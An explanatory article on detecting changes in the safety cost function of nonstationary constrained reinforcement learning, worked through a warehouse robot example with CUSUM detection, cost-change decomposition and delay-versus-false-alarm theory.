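# Detecting changes in the cost function in nonstationary safe reinforcement learning

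## Costs, constraints and the errors a detector can make

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a safety cost, which the agent must keep under a limit while it pursues reward. Safe reinforcement learning methods generally assume a fixed environment, as Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026). Real environments change, and a constraint written for the old conditions may not suit the new ones. A person or a program then has to work out whether the cost itself has changed, or only the rewards, the way the environment responds to actions, or the agent's own behaviour. An operator may tighten, relax or rewrite a safety constraint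 based on the answer.

### Rewards, costs and limits

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ and a reward function $r(s,a)$. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The agent follows a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

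A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, the rule that assigns a safety cost to taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a cost limit $d$. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

There can be several cost functions, each with its own limit. The limit $d$ has several names, including "safety threshold", "safety budget" and, in the training method *SGPC* (2026), "cost limit". The designers choose $d$, and the agent does not learn it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei call it "a human-selected hyperparameter" in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

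Ray and colleagues object to simply subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a designer cannot calculate before training which penalty will produce the level of safety she wants. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the software that accompanied their paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designers instead choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Separate records of reward and cost also help with detection, since an observer can at least look for a shift in one without the other.

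The limit in a CMDP applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed it in individual episodes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, including stricter ones in which every step must satisfy the limit and some in which the limit varies with time, as a speed limit does along a road. The averaged version remains one of the most popular. It makes detection a statistical problem, because the operator can't observe the expected cost and has to estimate it from individual costs, most of which are zero.

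### A warehouse robot

Take a robot that carries goods through a warehouse where people also work. A near miss with a person costs 1 and every other step costs 0; Ray and colleagues use the same kind of all-or-nothing cost in their benchmark. The robot spends 90% of its steps on open floor, where a near miss has probability 0.001 per step, and 10% in a loading bay, where the probability is 0.03. Suppose that the state records where the robot is but not where the people are, and that the risk depends only on the area. The cost function then has two values, 0.001 and 0.03, which are the average costs of a step in each place. The mean cost over all steps is

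$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.03 = 0.0039 ,$$

or about one near miss every 256 steps. The loading bay takes up a tenth of the robot's time and accounts for 77% of its near misses. It is a hazard in the ordinary safety sense: a state or action with high expected cost. The warehouse managers set the cost limit as the highest average number of near misses per step that they will accept. (CMDPs can use an average per step in place of a discounted sum.)

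The figure of 0.0039 depends on both the cost function and the 90/10 split. The split is an example of a visit distribution, which describes how often the current policy reaches each state and action. A bare count of near misses reflects both the cost function and the visit distribution, which is much of the reason a change in cost is hard to detect.

### What can change

For environments that change, Coursey and colleagues define a nonstationary CMDP. With $k$ as the label of a task, meaning a period during which conditions hold steady, it reads

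$$\big(S,\; A,\; \{p^{(k)}\},\; \{r^{(k)}\},\; \{c^{(k)}\},\; \{d^{(k)}\}\big).$$

The states and actions stay the same across tasks, but the dynamics, the reward, the cost function and the cost limit may each change. In the warehouse, a blocked aisle changes the dynamics because driving forward no longer takes the robot where it used to. The reward changes if the company starts to value deliveries from the loading bay more highly. The cost function changes if the company puts a second crew to work in the bay, because near misses there become more likely. The limit changes if managers decide after an accident to accept fewer near misses. Nobody needs a detector for the limit, since the people who set it know when they have changed it.

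The robot's near-miss count can also move when none of the four has changed. A robot that is still learning may discover that trips to the bay earn high reward and go there more often. Its mean cost then rises although no place in the warehouse has become more dangerous. The agent can also cause a real change in its environment. Tomashevskiy's (2026) survey, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, separates nonstationarity with outside causes from nonstationarity that the learning agent itself produces. Workers who learn to keep clear of a fast robot would be an example of the second kind, because the robot's driving causes the cost function to fall.

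Coursey and colleagues assume that the agent knows when one task ends and the next begins, so that their results don't depend on the quality of a separate mechanism for identifying tasks. They acknowledge that in real settings the changes "must be detected". It also matters which component has changed. In two of their three benchmarks, a simulated robot loses legs, which drastically changes its dynamics but leaves the speed rule that defines its cost unchanged. An alarm there would reflect a real change in the environment, but it would be a false alarm for a detector meant to find changes in the cost.

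### Sudden and gradual change

A change point is a moment when the process that generates the data changes abruptly. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives the example of a robot that navigates by past sensor data in a building where someone has since closed a door or moved the furniture. Drift is gradual change. The second crew in the loading bay produces a change point if the whole crew starts on a Monday morning, and drift if the company hires one worker a week through the autumn. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) separates how a change unfolds from what changes and from how visible the change is to the agent. That seems right, since any of the four components can change abruptly or gradually.

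The nonstationary CMDP of Coursey and colleagues suits change points because its tasks are discrete. Drift is harder to handle, and not only mathematically. If the risk in the bay rises a little every week, there is no obvious time from which to measure a detector's delay. Someone has to decide how large an increase matters and measure the delay from when the risk has risen by that much.

Work on change points also uses a term that is easy to misread in a discussion of safety. In Bayesian change-point detection the "hazard function" has nothing to do with danger. It is a prior assumption about when changes happen. Adams and MacKay define it as

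$$H(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{gap}}(\tau)}{\sum_{t \ge \tau} P_{\text{gap}}(t)},$$

where $P_{\text{gap}}(t)$ is the assumed probability that a stretch between two change points lasts $t$ steps. $H(\tau)$ is therefore the probability that a stretch ends at length $\tau$, given that it has lasted that long. If changes are as likely at one time as at another, $H$ is a constant $1/\lambda$, with $\lambda$ the average length of a stretch. *BLAST* (2025), a change-detection method for images, recommends this constant when nobody knows enough about the system to choose something better. For a series of measurements from the drilling of a well, Adams and MacKay set $\lambda$ to 250, which makes the hazard 0.004 per observation. The warehouse robot happens to have a mean cost of 0.0039 per step. The numbers nearly coincide, but the 0.004 is somebody's guess at how often conditions change, and the 0.0039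 is the rate at which a robot endangers people.

### False alarms, missed changes and delay

An online detector receives observations one at a time, and after each one it either raises an alarm or waits for more data. (Offline methods look back over a complete record to find where the changes were, which is useful for an inquiry but too late for a running robot.) Such a detector can go wrong in three ways:

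- A false alarm is an alarm raised when the quantity under test has not changed.
- A missed change is a real change that raises no alarm, or raises one too late to matter.
- Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm.

Whether an alarm is false depends on the quantity under test. If near misses become more frequent because the robot begins to spend more time in the loading bay, an alarm about the average cost is correct, but an alarm about the cost function, raised on the same data, is false. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses the usual statistical definition of the task, which is to detect a change in the distribution of the observations. Under that definition either alarm counts as a success, so a detector with an excellent record in the statistical literature can still mislead someone who uses it to revise a safety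 constraint.

No detector can minimise all three errors together. A typical detector keeps a running score that grows with the evidence for a change, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with simulated data. The observations vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and after the 500th the average moves to 0.1, a shift too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the classical CUSUM (cumulative sum) method raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the change much sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112, almost 400 observations before the change.

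Raising a detector's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens delays, and some of the delays become long enough to count as missed changes. At the extremes, a detector that raises an alarm at every step has no delay and misses nothing but is useless, while one that never raises an alarm avoids false alarms but misses every change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, uses the word "trigger-happy" for the pursuit of speed. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) sets out the usual approach, which is to fix a tolerable level for one kind of loss and then minimise the other.

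Better information eases the conflict between avoiding false alarms and detecting changes quickly. Large changes are easier to detect than small ones, and frequent observations shorten the delay in real time. Xie and colleagues point out that 60 observations take two months at one a day, but one second at 60 a second. The warehouse robot may record its position many times a second, but near misses are rare. In 3,000 steps on open floor it should have three on average, or six if the risk there doubled. But a robot whose risk had not changed would still have six or more about one time in twelve, by chance. Treating six as proof of a change will therefore cause many false alarms, but if the risk has doubled, waiting for stronger evidence leaves people exposed to it for longer.

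### What hangs on the alarm

In factory quality control, a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary inspection. In safe reinforcement learning, it may trigger a change to a constraint, so the harm depends on whether the constraint is tightened or loosened.

Suppose the managers meet their cost limit by capping the robot's time in the loading bay at 10% of its steps, and the crew later moves out of the bay without anyone noticing. If the workers have left the building, the cap only reduces deliveries unnecessarily. If they have moved onto the open floor, the cap no longer protects anyone and may even steer the robot towards them. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) makes the general point that a fixed constraint can become unsafe or needlessly conservative as conditions change.

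Detecting a change late is a separate problem, because the delay reduces the time left to adapt. In another paper, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), Tomashevskiy observes that a fast-changing environment may leave too little time to put a revision into effect, even when the right one is available. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns of transient safety violations whenever the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt.

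If the crew has not moved but a false alarm indicates that the bay has become safe, the managers lift the cap. Every step the robot then takes in the bay instead of on open floor adds 0.029 to the expected number of near misses, so a thousand such steps add 29. If a false alarm instead indicates that the bay has become more dangerous, the managers lower the cap. The company loses some deliveries, and the robot endangers fewer people than before. This mistake is less serious, but if repeated false alarms shut the robot out of the bay, it does little useful work.

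Which error is more dangerous therefore depends on whether the detector is used to tighten a constraint when cost rises or to relax one when cost falls. Missing a rise leaves people exposed because the constraint is not tightened, and falsely detecting a fall also leaves them exposed because the constraint is relaxed when it should not be.

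## Separating a change in cost from changes in dynamics, reward or behaviour

Suppose the warehouse managers find that near misses have roughly tripled, from 0.0039 to 0.0126 per step. The warehouse may have become more dangerous, or the robot may be spending more time in the warehouse's dangerous areas. The managers can tell these explanations apart with a little algebra and good records, but several common faults in the records make one look like the other.

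### Splitting the change in expected cost

Write $\mu(s,a)$ for the visit distribution, measured as a share of all steps. The expected cost per step is

$$J = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

Put a prime on the values after the change. Adding and subtracting $\sum \mu' c$ then gives

$$J' - J = \sum_{s,a} \mu'(s,a)\,\big[c'(s,a) - c(s,a)\big] \;+\; \sum_{s,a} \big[\mu'(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\big]\, c(s,a).$$

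The first sum weights the change in cost by the new visits and is zero if the cost function has stayed the same. The second weights the change in visits by the old cost and is zero if the robot goes to the same places as often as before. The split is exact, and it also holds for a discounted total if $\mu$ discounts later visits.

Two quite different events would produce the managers' figure. In the first, the bay becomes more dangerous and its rate of near misses rises from 0.03 to 0.117, while the robot still spends 10% of its steps there:

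$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.117 = 0.0126 .$$

In the second, a blocked aisle diverts the robot, which now spends 40% of its steps in a bay no more dangerous than before:

$$0.6 \times 0.001 + 0.4 \times 0.03 = 0.0126 .$$

The increase is 0.0087 in both cases, but it comes entirely from the cost term in the first and entirely from the visits term in the second.

A detector that receives only the mean cost can't distinguish these events, however long it runs. Counting the near misses in the bay barely helps, since 1,000 steps should produce 11.7 of them if the bay has become more dangerous and 12 if the robot has been diverted. The managers have to divide that count by the number of steps the robot spent in the bay, which is 100 in the first case and 400 in the second.

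The right response depends on which change occurred. If the bay has become more dangerous, the managers must cut the robot's time there to 2.5% of its steps to bring the mean back to 0.0039. If boxes are blocking an aisle, they need only move the boxes. If they mistake a more dangerous bay for a blocked aisle, they will leave the 10% cap in place, and near misses will continue at three times the old rate. If they make the opposite mistake, they will restrict the robot's time in a bay that is no more dangerous than before.

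Some detectors for rewards work on an overall average. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares a trained agent's rewards with a record of its earlier ones, and requires the agent's policy to stay fixed. This rules out the agent's learning as an explanation for a change, but a blocked aisle would still change where the agent goes, which could change its rewards. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) examines the best achievable long-run reward, which a change in either the dynamics or the reward function can alter.

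The split also suggests how to build an agent that adapts well to a changed cost. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, 2026) point out that safe reinforcement learning methods usually learn to predict future cost directly. This mixes the costs with the dynamics, so a change in cost alone forces the agent to relearn both. Their agent separately learns a forecast of its future visits to each state and a set of weights that converts those visits into cost. When the cost changes, it can keep the forecast and relearn only the weights. In a simple two-dimensional grid where the experimenters could move the costly cells, the agent adapted within a few interactions. The method speeds up retraining but doesn't address how to detect that the cost has changed.

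When cost and visits change together, the split between them is partly a matter of convention. Suppose the bay's rate rises to 0.117 and the robot also spends 40% of its steps there. The mean goes up by 0.0435, and the formula above attributes 80% of that to cost. An equally exact formula, which weights the change in cost by the old visits and the change in visits by the new cost, attributes only 20% to cost. The two attributions differ by 0.0261. This amount arises only because both changes happened, and more data will not settle how to divide it. One compromise is to average over the possible orders (the Shapley value, from game theory), which here gives 50%. The cost function has changed under any convention, because the bay's rate has risen by 0.087.

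A more serious problem is that changes in cost can cancel. If the crew moves from the bay onto the open floor, for example, the bay's rate might fall from 0.03 to 0.003 and the floor's rise from 0.001 to 0.004. The mean cost is still

$$0.9 \times 0.004 + 0.1 \times 0.003 = 0.0039 ,$$

and both terms of the split are zero, although the cap on bay time has stopped protecting anyone. To find this change the managers have to look at each area separately.

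### Testing each component

The same idea gives a procedure for a robot in operation:

1. During a reference period in which conditions are stable, record the state, action, next state, reward and cost of every step. Fit three models, which predict the next state, the reward and the cost from the state and action.
2. At each later step, compute the residuals, the differences between what happened and what each model predicted. In the bay, the cost residual is 0.97 after a near miss and −0.03 otherwise. These average zero while the rate is 0.03, and 0.087 if it rises to 0.117.
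3. Run a change detector, such as CUSUM, on each stream of residuals, with separate streams for separate areas.
4. Compare the streams that raise alarms with the pattern that each kind of change should produce.

If the robot makes more trips to an unchanged bay, the detector receives more cost residuals from that bay, but they still average zero, which is the advantage of monitoring residuals instead of the mean cost.

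*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses a version of this procedure for agents without safety costs. It keeps one stream of rewards for every combination of state, action and step of the episode. To track the dynamics, it also keeps a stream for each possible next state under each combination, recording a 1 when the agent arrives there and a 0 otherwise. A change in the dynamics then changes the average of at least one of these streams. A safety cost could have its own streams, like the reward. The number of streams grows quickly, though. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the method needs 800 streams for rewards and 16,000 for transitions. Because a good learner seldom takes actions with low estimated value, DARLING also schedules episodes of random actions to collect data on them. A safety constraint may forbid some of these random actions.

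Gerogiannis and colleagues make a good case for testing the components directly, as DARLING does. They compare it with MASTER, an earlier method that looks for changes indirectly, by checking whether the agent performs worse than theory allows in a stable environment. They calculate that in problems with a finite number of states, MASTER would need at least $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ episodes before its test could raise an alarm, while their own experiments last 50,000. But DARLING does not use the information about which component changed, since an alarm from any stream erases everything the agent has learned and all the detection records. The experiments measure total reward, so they do not show how often the correct test raised the alarm.

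In *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, Chen and Luo (2022) study an agent that tries to reach a goal at the least total cost, so "cost" here is what the agent minimises, not a separate safety signal. They estimate costs and transitions separately because changes in the two carry different weights in their regret bounds. Their first test uses only cost information and, when it detects a change, resets only the cost estimates. The second test mainly guards against changes in transitions, but its statistic includes the estimated cost of reaching the goal from the next state, so a change in cost can also affect it. When this test detects a change, it resets both estimates. Testing the next state itself, rather than an estimate of its value, would better show an operator which component changed.

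The table shows the patterns to expect when the models are accurate, the sensors work and the cost depends only on the recorded state and action.

| What changed | Next-state residuals | Reward residuals | Cost residuals | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost function (a second crew in the bay) | No shift | No shift | Shift | No shift until the agent adapts |
| Dynamics (a blocked aisle) | Shift | No shift | No shift | Usually shift |
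| Reward (bay deliveries earn more) | No shift | Shift | No shift | Shift once the agent adapts |
| Agent's behaviour (it is still learning) | No shift | No shift | No shift | Shift |
| Cost limit | No shift | No shift | No shift | No shift until the agent adapts |

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) observes that in a deterministic environment, if an agent with an unchanged, deterministic policy starts to visit new states, the dynamics have almost certainly changed. Operators can check whether the policy has changed because they have the software.

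Other events trigger several alarms at once. In the driving model of *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, a single hidden context determines the dynamics, the reward and the cost. Denser or more aggressive traffic changes both what happens after a given manoeuvre and how risky it is, so alarms for the dynamics and the cost would both be correct. An operator who expects only one component to change, and dismisses the cost alarm as a side effect of the change in dynamics, would miss a real rise in danger.

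A new cost limit does not affect the residuals, because it is the managers' decision and not a property of the warehouse. If the managers raise the limit and the agent responds by visiting the bay more often, the data look exactly like those of an agent that is still learning. The managers therefore have to tell both the agent and whoever runs the detector about the change. Girstl and colleagues contrast their method with the budgeted Markov decision process, a model in which operators can change the limit without retraining the agent but the cost function stays fixed. Telling the agent may not be enough, because Run and Ding warn that an agent that adapts from its recent history may treat an explicit signal as irrelevant.

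### Where the separation breaks down

Many safety costs depend on what an action leads to. Suppose the robot gains a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest person, and a near miss now means ending a step within 30 centimetres of someone. The cost of an action is then an average over the states that may follow it:

$$c(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s,a,s'),$$

where $g$ is 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise. If someone polishes the floor and the robot begins to slide, $p$ changes and $c(s,a)$ rises with it, although the rule $g$ is the same as ever. Both the next-state and the cost residuals will shift. The benchmarks in which Coursey and colleagues remove a robot's legs raise the same issue: if the robot incurs the cost for its speed after a movement, the same motor command in the same posture may now have a different cost.

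The remedy is to fit a second cost model that also takes the next state as input. If its residuals stay near zero while those of the first model shift, a change in the dynamics explains the rise in cost. An alarm on $c(s,a)$ is still correct, because the action has become more dangerous, but it would be wrong to conclude that the definition of a near miss has changed.

Variables missing from the recorded state cause more trouble, because they can make a change in behaviour look like a change in cost. Suppose the risk in the bay is 0.01 per step when no lorry is there and 0.11 while workers unload one. If lorries are present for 20% of the robot's steps in the bay, the average risk is 0.03, as before. A new delivery schedule then sends the robot there at busier times, so that lorries are present for 60% of those steps and the average rises to 0.07. The risks with and without a lorry are unchanged,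 but the robot's state does not include lorries, so the cost residuals shift and the detector raises an alarm. The number of near misses per step in the bay, which resolved the earlier case, would mislead the managers here. A sensor at the bay door would fix this by adding the presence of a lorry to the recorded state.

Whether an event counts as a change in cost depends on what the state includes. The warehouse robot's original state omits people's positions, so the arrival of a second crew changes $c(s,a)$. If the state included everyone's position, the same event could appear as a change in the dynamics, because more people would walk through the bay but passing one at a given distance would be as dangerous as before.

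Research on distribution shift, which studies why a statistical result differs between two datasets, faces the same difficulty. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, split a change in an average among its causes. They assume that no hidden variable differs between the two samples and also affects both the explanatory variables and the outcome. The delivery schedule violates that assumption. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (2023) compares original experiments with later attempts to repeat them, and attributes whatever the measured differences cannot explain to "residual factors", which include subtle changes in procedure and hidden differences between the people studied. A shift in cost residuals is a similar unexplained remainder, so the managers can conclude from it that their cost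 model no longer fits, but they still have to find out why.

One possible reason is a fault in the cost sensor. If it stops detecting half of all near misses, the recorded rate in the bay falls from 0.03 to 0.015, just as it would if the bay had become twice as safe. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, list changes in measurement error among the reasons the relationship between conditions and outcomes can change. A fall by the same proportion everywhere is weak evidence of a sensor fault, since workers seldom become more careful by the same factor in every part of a building. Before relaxing a constraint, the managers should stage a few near misses with a dummy or have someone review a sample of the video. Run and Ding make the related point that, when signals may be corrupted, an agent has to judge how trustworthy its evidence is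 as well as how recent.

Missing and late records also tend to make the warehouse look safer than it is. Suppose a supervisor takes a week to confirm near misses from video. If the software stores a zero for every unconfirmed step, the latest week will always seem free of near misses. It should treat those steps as unknown until the supervisor reviews them. But if the supervisor watches only the clips that look dangerous, ignoring the unwatched steps makes the estimated near-miss rate too high. The managers would then also need a random sample of ordinary clips.

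An inaccurate cost model can cause a false alarm even when every record is correct. Take the crudest model possible, which predicts a cost of 0.0039 everywhere. Its residuals average zero in the reference period, because it is too high on the open floor and too low in the bay by amounts that balance. When the blocked aisle sends the robot to the bay for 40% of its steps, the balance is lost and the average residual becomes 0.0087. The detector has gone back to monitoring the mean. More generally, if the true cost is $c$ and the model predicts $\hat c$, the average residual after a change in visits alone is

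$$\sum_{s,a} \mu'(s,a)\,\big[c(s,a) - \hat c(s,a)\big],$$

so a model has to be accurate where the robot goes now, and not only where it used to go.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues offer some protection. The quantity that the managers need is the old cost under the new visits, $\sum \mu' c$, and there are two ways to estimate it. One takes a cost model fitted to the old data and averages its predictions over the new visits. The other goes back to the old near misses and gives more weight to those from places that the robot now visits more. In 10,000 old steps the managers should expect 9 near misses on the floor and 30 in the bay. Weighting these by $0.6/0.9$ and $0.4/0.1$ gives 6 and 120, or 0.0126 per step, which matches the new mean and leaves no increase for a change in cost to explain. A combined estimate uses the weights to correct the model's errors:

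$$\sum_{s,a} \mu'(s,a)\,\hat c(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,\frac{\mu'(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,\big[c(s,a) - \hat c(s,a)\big].$$

It is correct if either the model or the weights are correct. With the crude model, the first sum is 0.0039 and the second is 0.0087, so the total is again 0.0126. In practice, the managers would estimate the second sum from the residuals of the old data.

No correction can supply data from places the robot had never visited. If the diversion takes it through a storeroom for the first time, there is no old cost to compare with the new one. Near misses there are evidence that the storeroom is dangerous, but not that the cost function has changed. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two periods only over conditions that are common in both, and report separately how much of the change comes from conditions that were rare or absent before.

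Continuous measurements bring a more basic difficulty. In the example, the robot returns to each of the two areas thousands of times. If the state is an exact position, the robot almost never returns to the same one, so any comparison of a place before and after must assume that nearby positions have similar risks. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) show in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They study tests of whether an outcome depends on its conditions in the same way in two samples, including tests whose false alarm probability is at most 5% in every situation where nothing has changed. If the conditions are continuous and nothing further is assumed, such a test detects any given change with probability at most 5%, whatever the sample size, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

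Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, studies a closely related problem under the weaker requirement that the false alarm probability settles at or below 5% as data accumulate. It may take longer to settle in some situations than in others. Sutherland constructs a test that detects every real dependence with probability above 5% and eventually detects any dependence above a chosen size. But every test of this kind detects some dependences hardly more than 5% of the time. A detector that uses a neural network to predict cost from position therefore relies on the network's smoothness assumptions, even if they are unstated. Those assumptions may be poor at the edge of a walkway, where the risk can jump within a few centimetres.

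### A changed cost and an obsolete constraint

Even with a perfect test of the cost function, the managers would not know everything they need to. They impose rules on the robot, such as a cap on bay time, to control a cost, and such a rule can stop working while the cost function stays the same.

For example, a robot needs more distance to stop on a slippery floor. At speed $v$, it needs about $v^2/(2fg)$, where $f$ is the friction coefficient between its wheels and the floor and $g$ is here the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, this is about 0.34 metres on a dry floor with $f = 0.6$ and 1.02 metres on a wet floor with $f = 0.2$. A rule that keeps the robot half a metre behind any person is therefore adequate on the dry floor but dangerous on the wet one. A collision is as bad as before, so a test for changes in the cost function should not raise an alarm. The next-state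 residuals do change, because the robot keeps travelling further after braking than the model predicts. An alarm about the dynamics can therefore be a reason to tighten a constraint.

To keep constraints from going out of date, Tomashevskiy, in the work on adaptive constraints, proposes to hold the goal constant, for instance avoiding collisions, and to let concrete requirements such as the following distance vary with conditions. Tomashevskiy's paper on forecasting constraints expresses the goal as a clearance,

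$$\min_j \big[\text{dist}_j - (\ell_0 + h v)\big],$$

where $\text{dist}_j$ is the distance to vehicle $j$, $v$ is the agent's own speed, and $\ell_0$ and $h$ set the safe distance. The agent must keep the clearance above zero. This is closer to the real aim than a fixed following distance, because the required gap grows with speed. But $\ell_0$ and $h$ contain assumptions about braking. If they stay fixed when the road becomes slippery, even a perfect forecast of the clearance will not keep the agent safe.

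The cost function can also change without the constraint needing revision. Suppose the managers' limit is 0.005 near misses per step. If the robot spends 10% of its time in the bay, the rate there can rise from 0.03 to 0.041 before the mean reaches the limit. An increase to 0.035 is a real change in cost, and a good detector will find it with enough data, but the existing cap still keeps the mean below the limit.

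## Theory of detection delay and false alarms

A well-designed detector needs about 121 steps in the loading bay to detect a rise in risk there from 0.03 to 0.117, and more than 22,000 to detect a rise to 0.035 with the same alarm threshold. Both figures come from a formula that relates the delay to the size of the change, the rarity of near misses and the rate of false alarms the managers will tolerate. The formula assumes that the designer knows the rate of near misses before and after the change. Managers seldom know both rates, and detectors that must estimate them take longer.

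### How CUSUM works

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 for quality control in factories. Factories were then using Walter Shewhart's control charts, which compared each measurement with fixed limits and ignored earlier ones. That makes small changes slow to detect, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in their introduction to the field, *Quickest Change Detection*. Such a chart would be useless for costs of 0 and 1, since it could only raise an alarm at every near miss or at none.

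CUSUM accumulates evidence over many steps. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of observing $x$ before the change and $f_1(x)$ the probability after it. The evidence in one observation is the log-likelihood ratio,

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

with natural logarithms throughout. For a rise from 0.03 to 0.117, a near miss contributes $\log(0.117/0.03) = 1.361$ and a safe step contributes $\log(0.883/0.97) = -0.094$. CUSUM keeps a score $W$, which starts at zero and follows the recursion

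$$W_{n+1} = \max\big(0,\; W_n + \ell(x_{n+1})\big).$$

It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $b$.

A near miss raises the score from zero to 1.361, and fifteen safe steps then bring it back to zero. At the old rate, the robot has a near miss in the bay about every 33 steps, so the score usually returns to zero before the next one. The score climbs at the new rate because near misses come about every 8.5 steps.

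The reset at zero matters because evidence that the bay had not changed last month has no bearing on whether it changed this morning. Without the reset, 1,000 steps at the old rate would leave the score at about −50, and after a change the test would need about 660 steps just to get back to zero. With the reset, $W_n$ equals the largest total of evidence over any run of steps that ends now, or zero if every such total is negative. CUSUM therefore covers every possible start time for the change while storing only one number.

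### The delay formula

After the change, each observation adds on average

$$D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = \sum_x f_1(x) \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

to the evidence. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data from $f_1$ can be told from data from $f_0$. For the rise in the bay it is $0.117 \times 1.361 - 0.883 \times 0.094 = 0.076$.

The theory also needs a measure of false alarms. Without a prior on when changes happen, Veeravalli and Banerjee note, the probability of a false alarm is not well defined. Statisticians use the false-alarm rate instead, which is one divided by the average time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. Gary Lorden, whose early work on change detection grew out of projects with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory according to *Beyond boundaries*, proved the main result in 1971. A threshold of $b = |\log \alpha|$ keeps the false-alarm rate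 at or below $\alpha$, and

$$\text{worst-case delay} \approx \frac{|\log \alpha|}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)} .$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, no other test with the same false-alarm rate improves on this ratio. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) points out that the formula divides the evidence needed for an alarm by the evidence each observation supplies. The paper looks for when a language model's output becomes unreliable, using 33 measurements on each token (a word or piece of a word). Each token supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, so the minimum delay is 1.3 tokens at a false-alarm rate of 0.01. A step in the bay supplies 46 times less evidence.

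Lorden's criterion measures the delay under the least favourable change time and the least favourable data before the change. The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls this a "worst-worst-case" delay. Moshe Pollak's milder criterion averages over the earlier data. Tze Leung Lai later showed that the same lower bound applies to Pollak's criterion, and extended the theory to dependent observations. For CUSUM, the two criteria give the same worst-case delay. Its score never falls below zero, so the worst case is a change that arrives when the score is exactly zero.

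Suppose the managers choose $\alpha = 0.0001$. The threshold is then 9.21, and the delay for the rise to 0.117 is $9.21/0.076$, or about 121 steps in the bay. The robot spends 10% of its time there, so this takes about 1,210 steps in all. The robot should have 14 near misses in the bay before the alarm, about ten more than at the old rate.

An $\alpha$ of 0.0001 means an average of at least 10,000 steps in the bay before a false alarm, not a 0.0001 probability of a false alarm over the whole run. If the average were exactly 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 10,000 steps would be about 63%. The guarantee is very conservative in this example, and a rough calculation puts the true average at several hundred thousand steps. Managers who set the threshold by simulation could therefore lower it and detect the change sooner. They can also reduce false alarms with little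 added delay. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, making $\alpha$ a hundred times smaller adds only 60 steps.

### Rare costs and falling costs

If near misses are rare and their rate goes from $p$ to $rp$, the divergence is approximately

$$p\,(r \log r - r + 1).$$

For a given ratio $r$ of new to old risk, the detection delay is inversely proportional to the old risk $p$. A CUSUM test with a threshold of 9.21 takes about 23,800 steps to detect a doubling of risk from 0.001 to 0.002 on the open floor, and about 764 steps to detect a doubling from 0.03 to 0.06 in the bay. Nearly all the useful evidence comes from near misses, so the robot has between 45 and 50 of them before the alarm in either place, but they arrive 30 times more slowly on the floor. False alarms are also less frequent there by a similar factor, so the managers could use a lower threshold on the floor,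 but they would still have to wait for several near misses.

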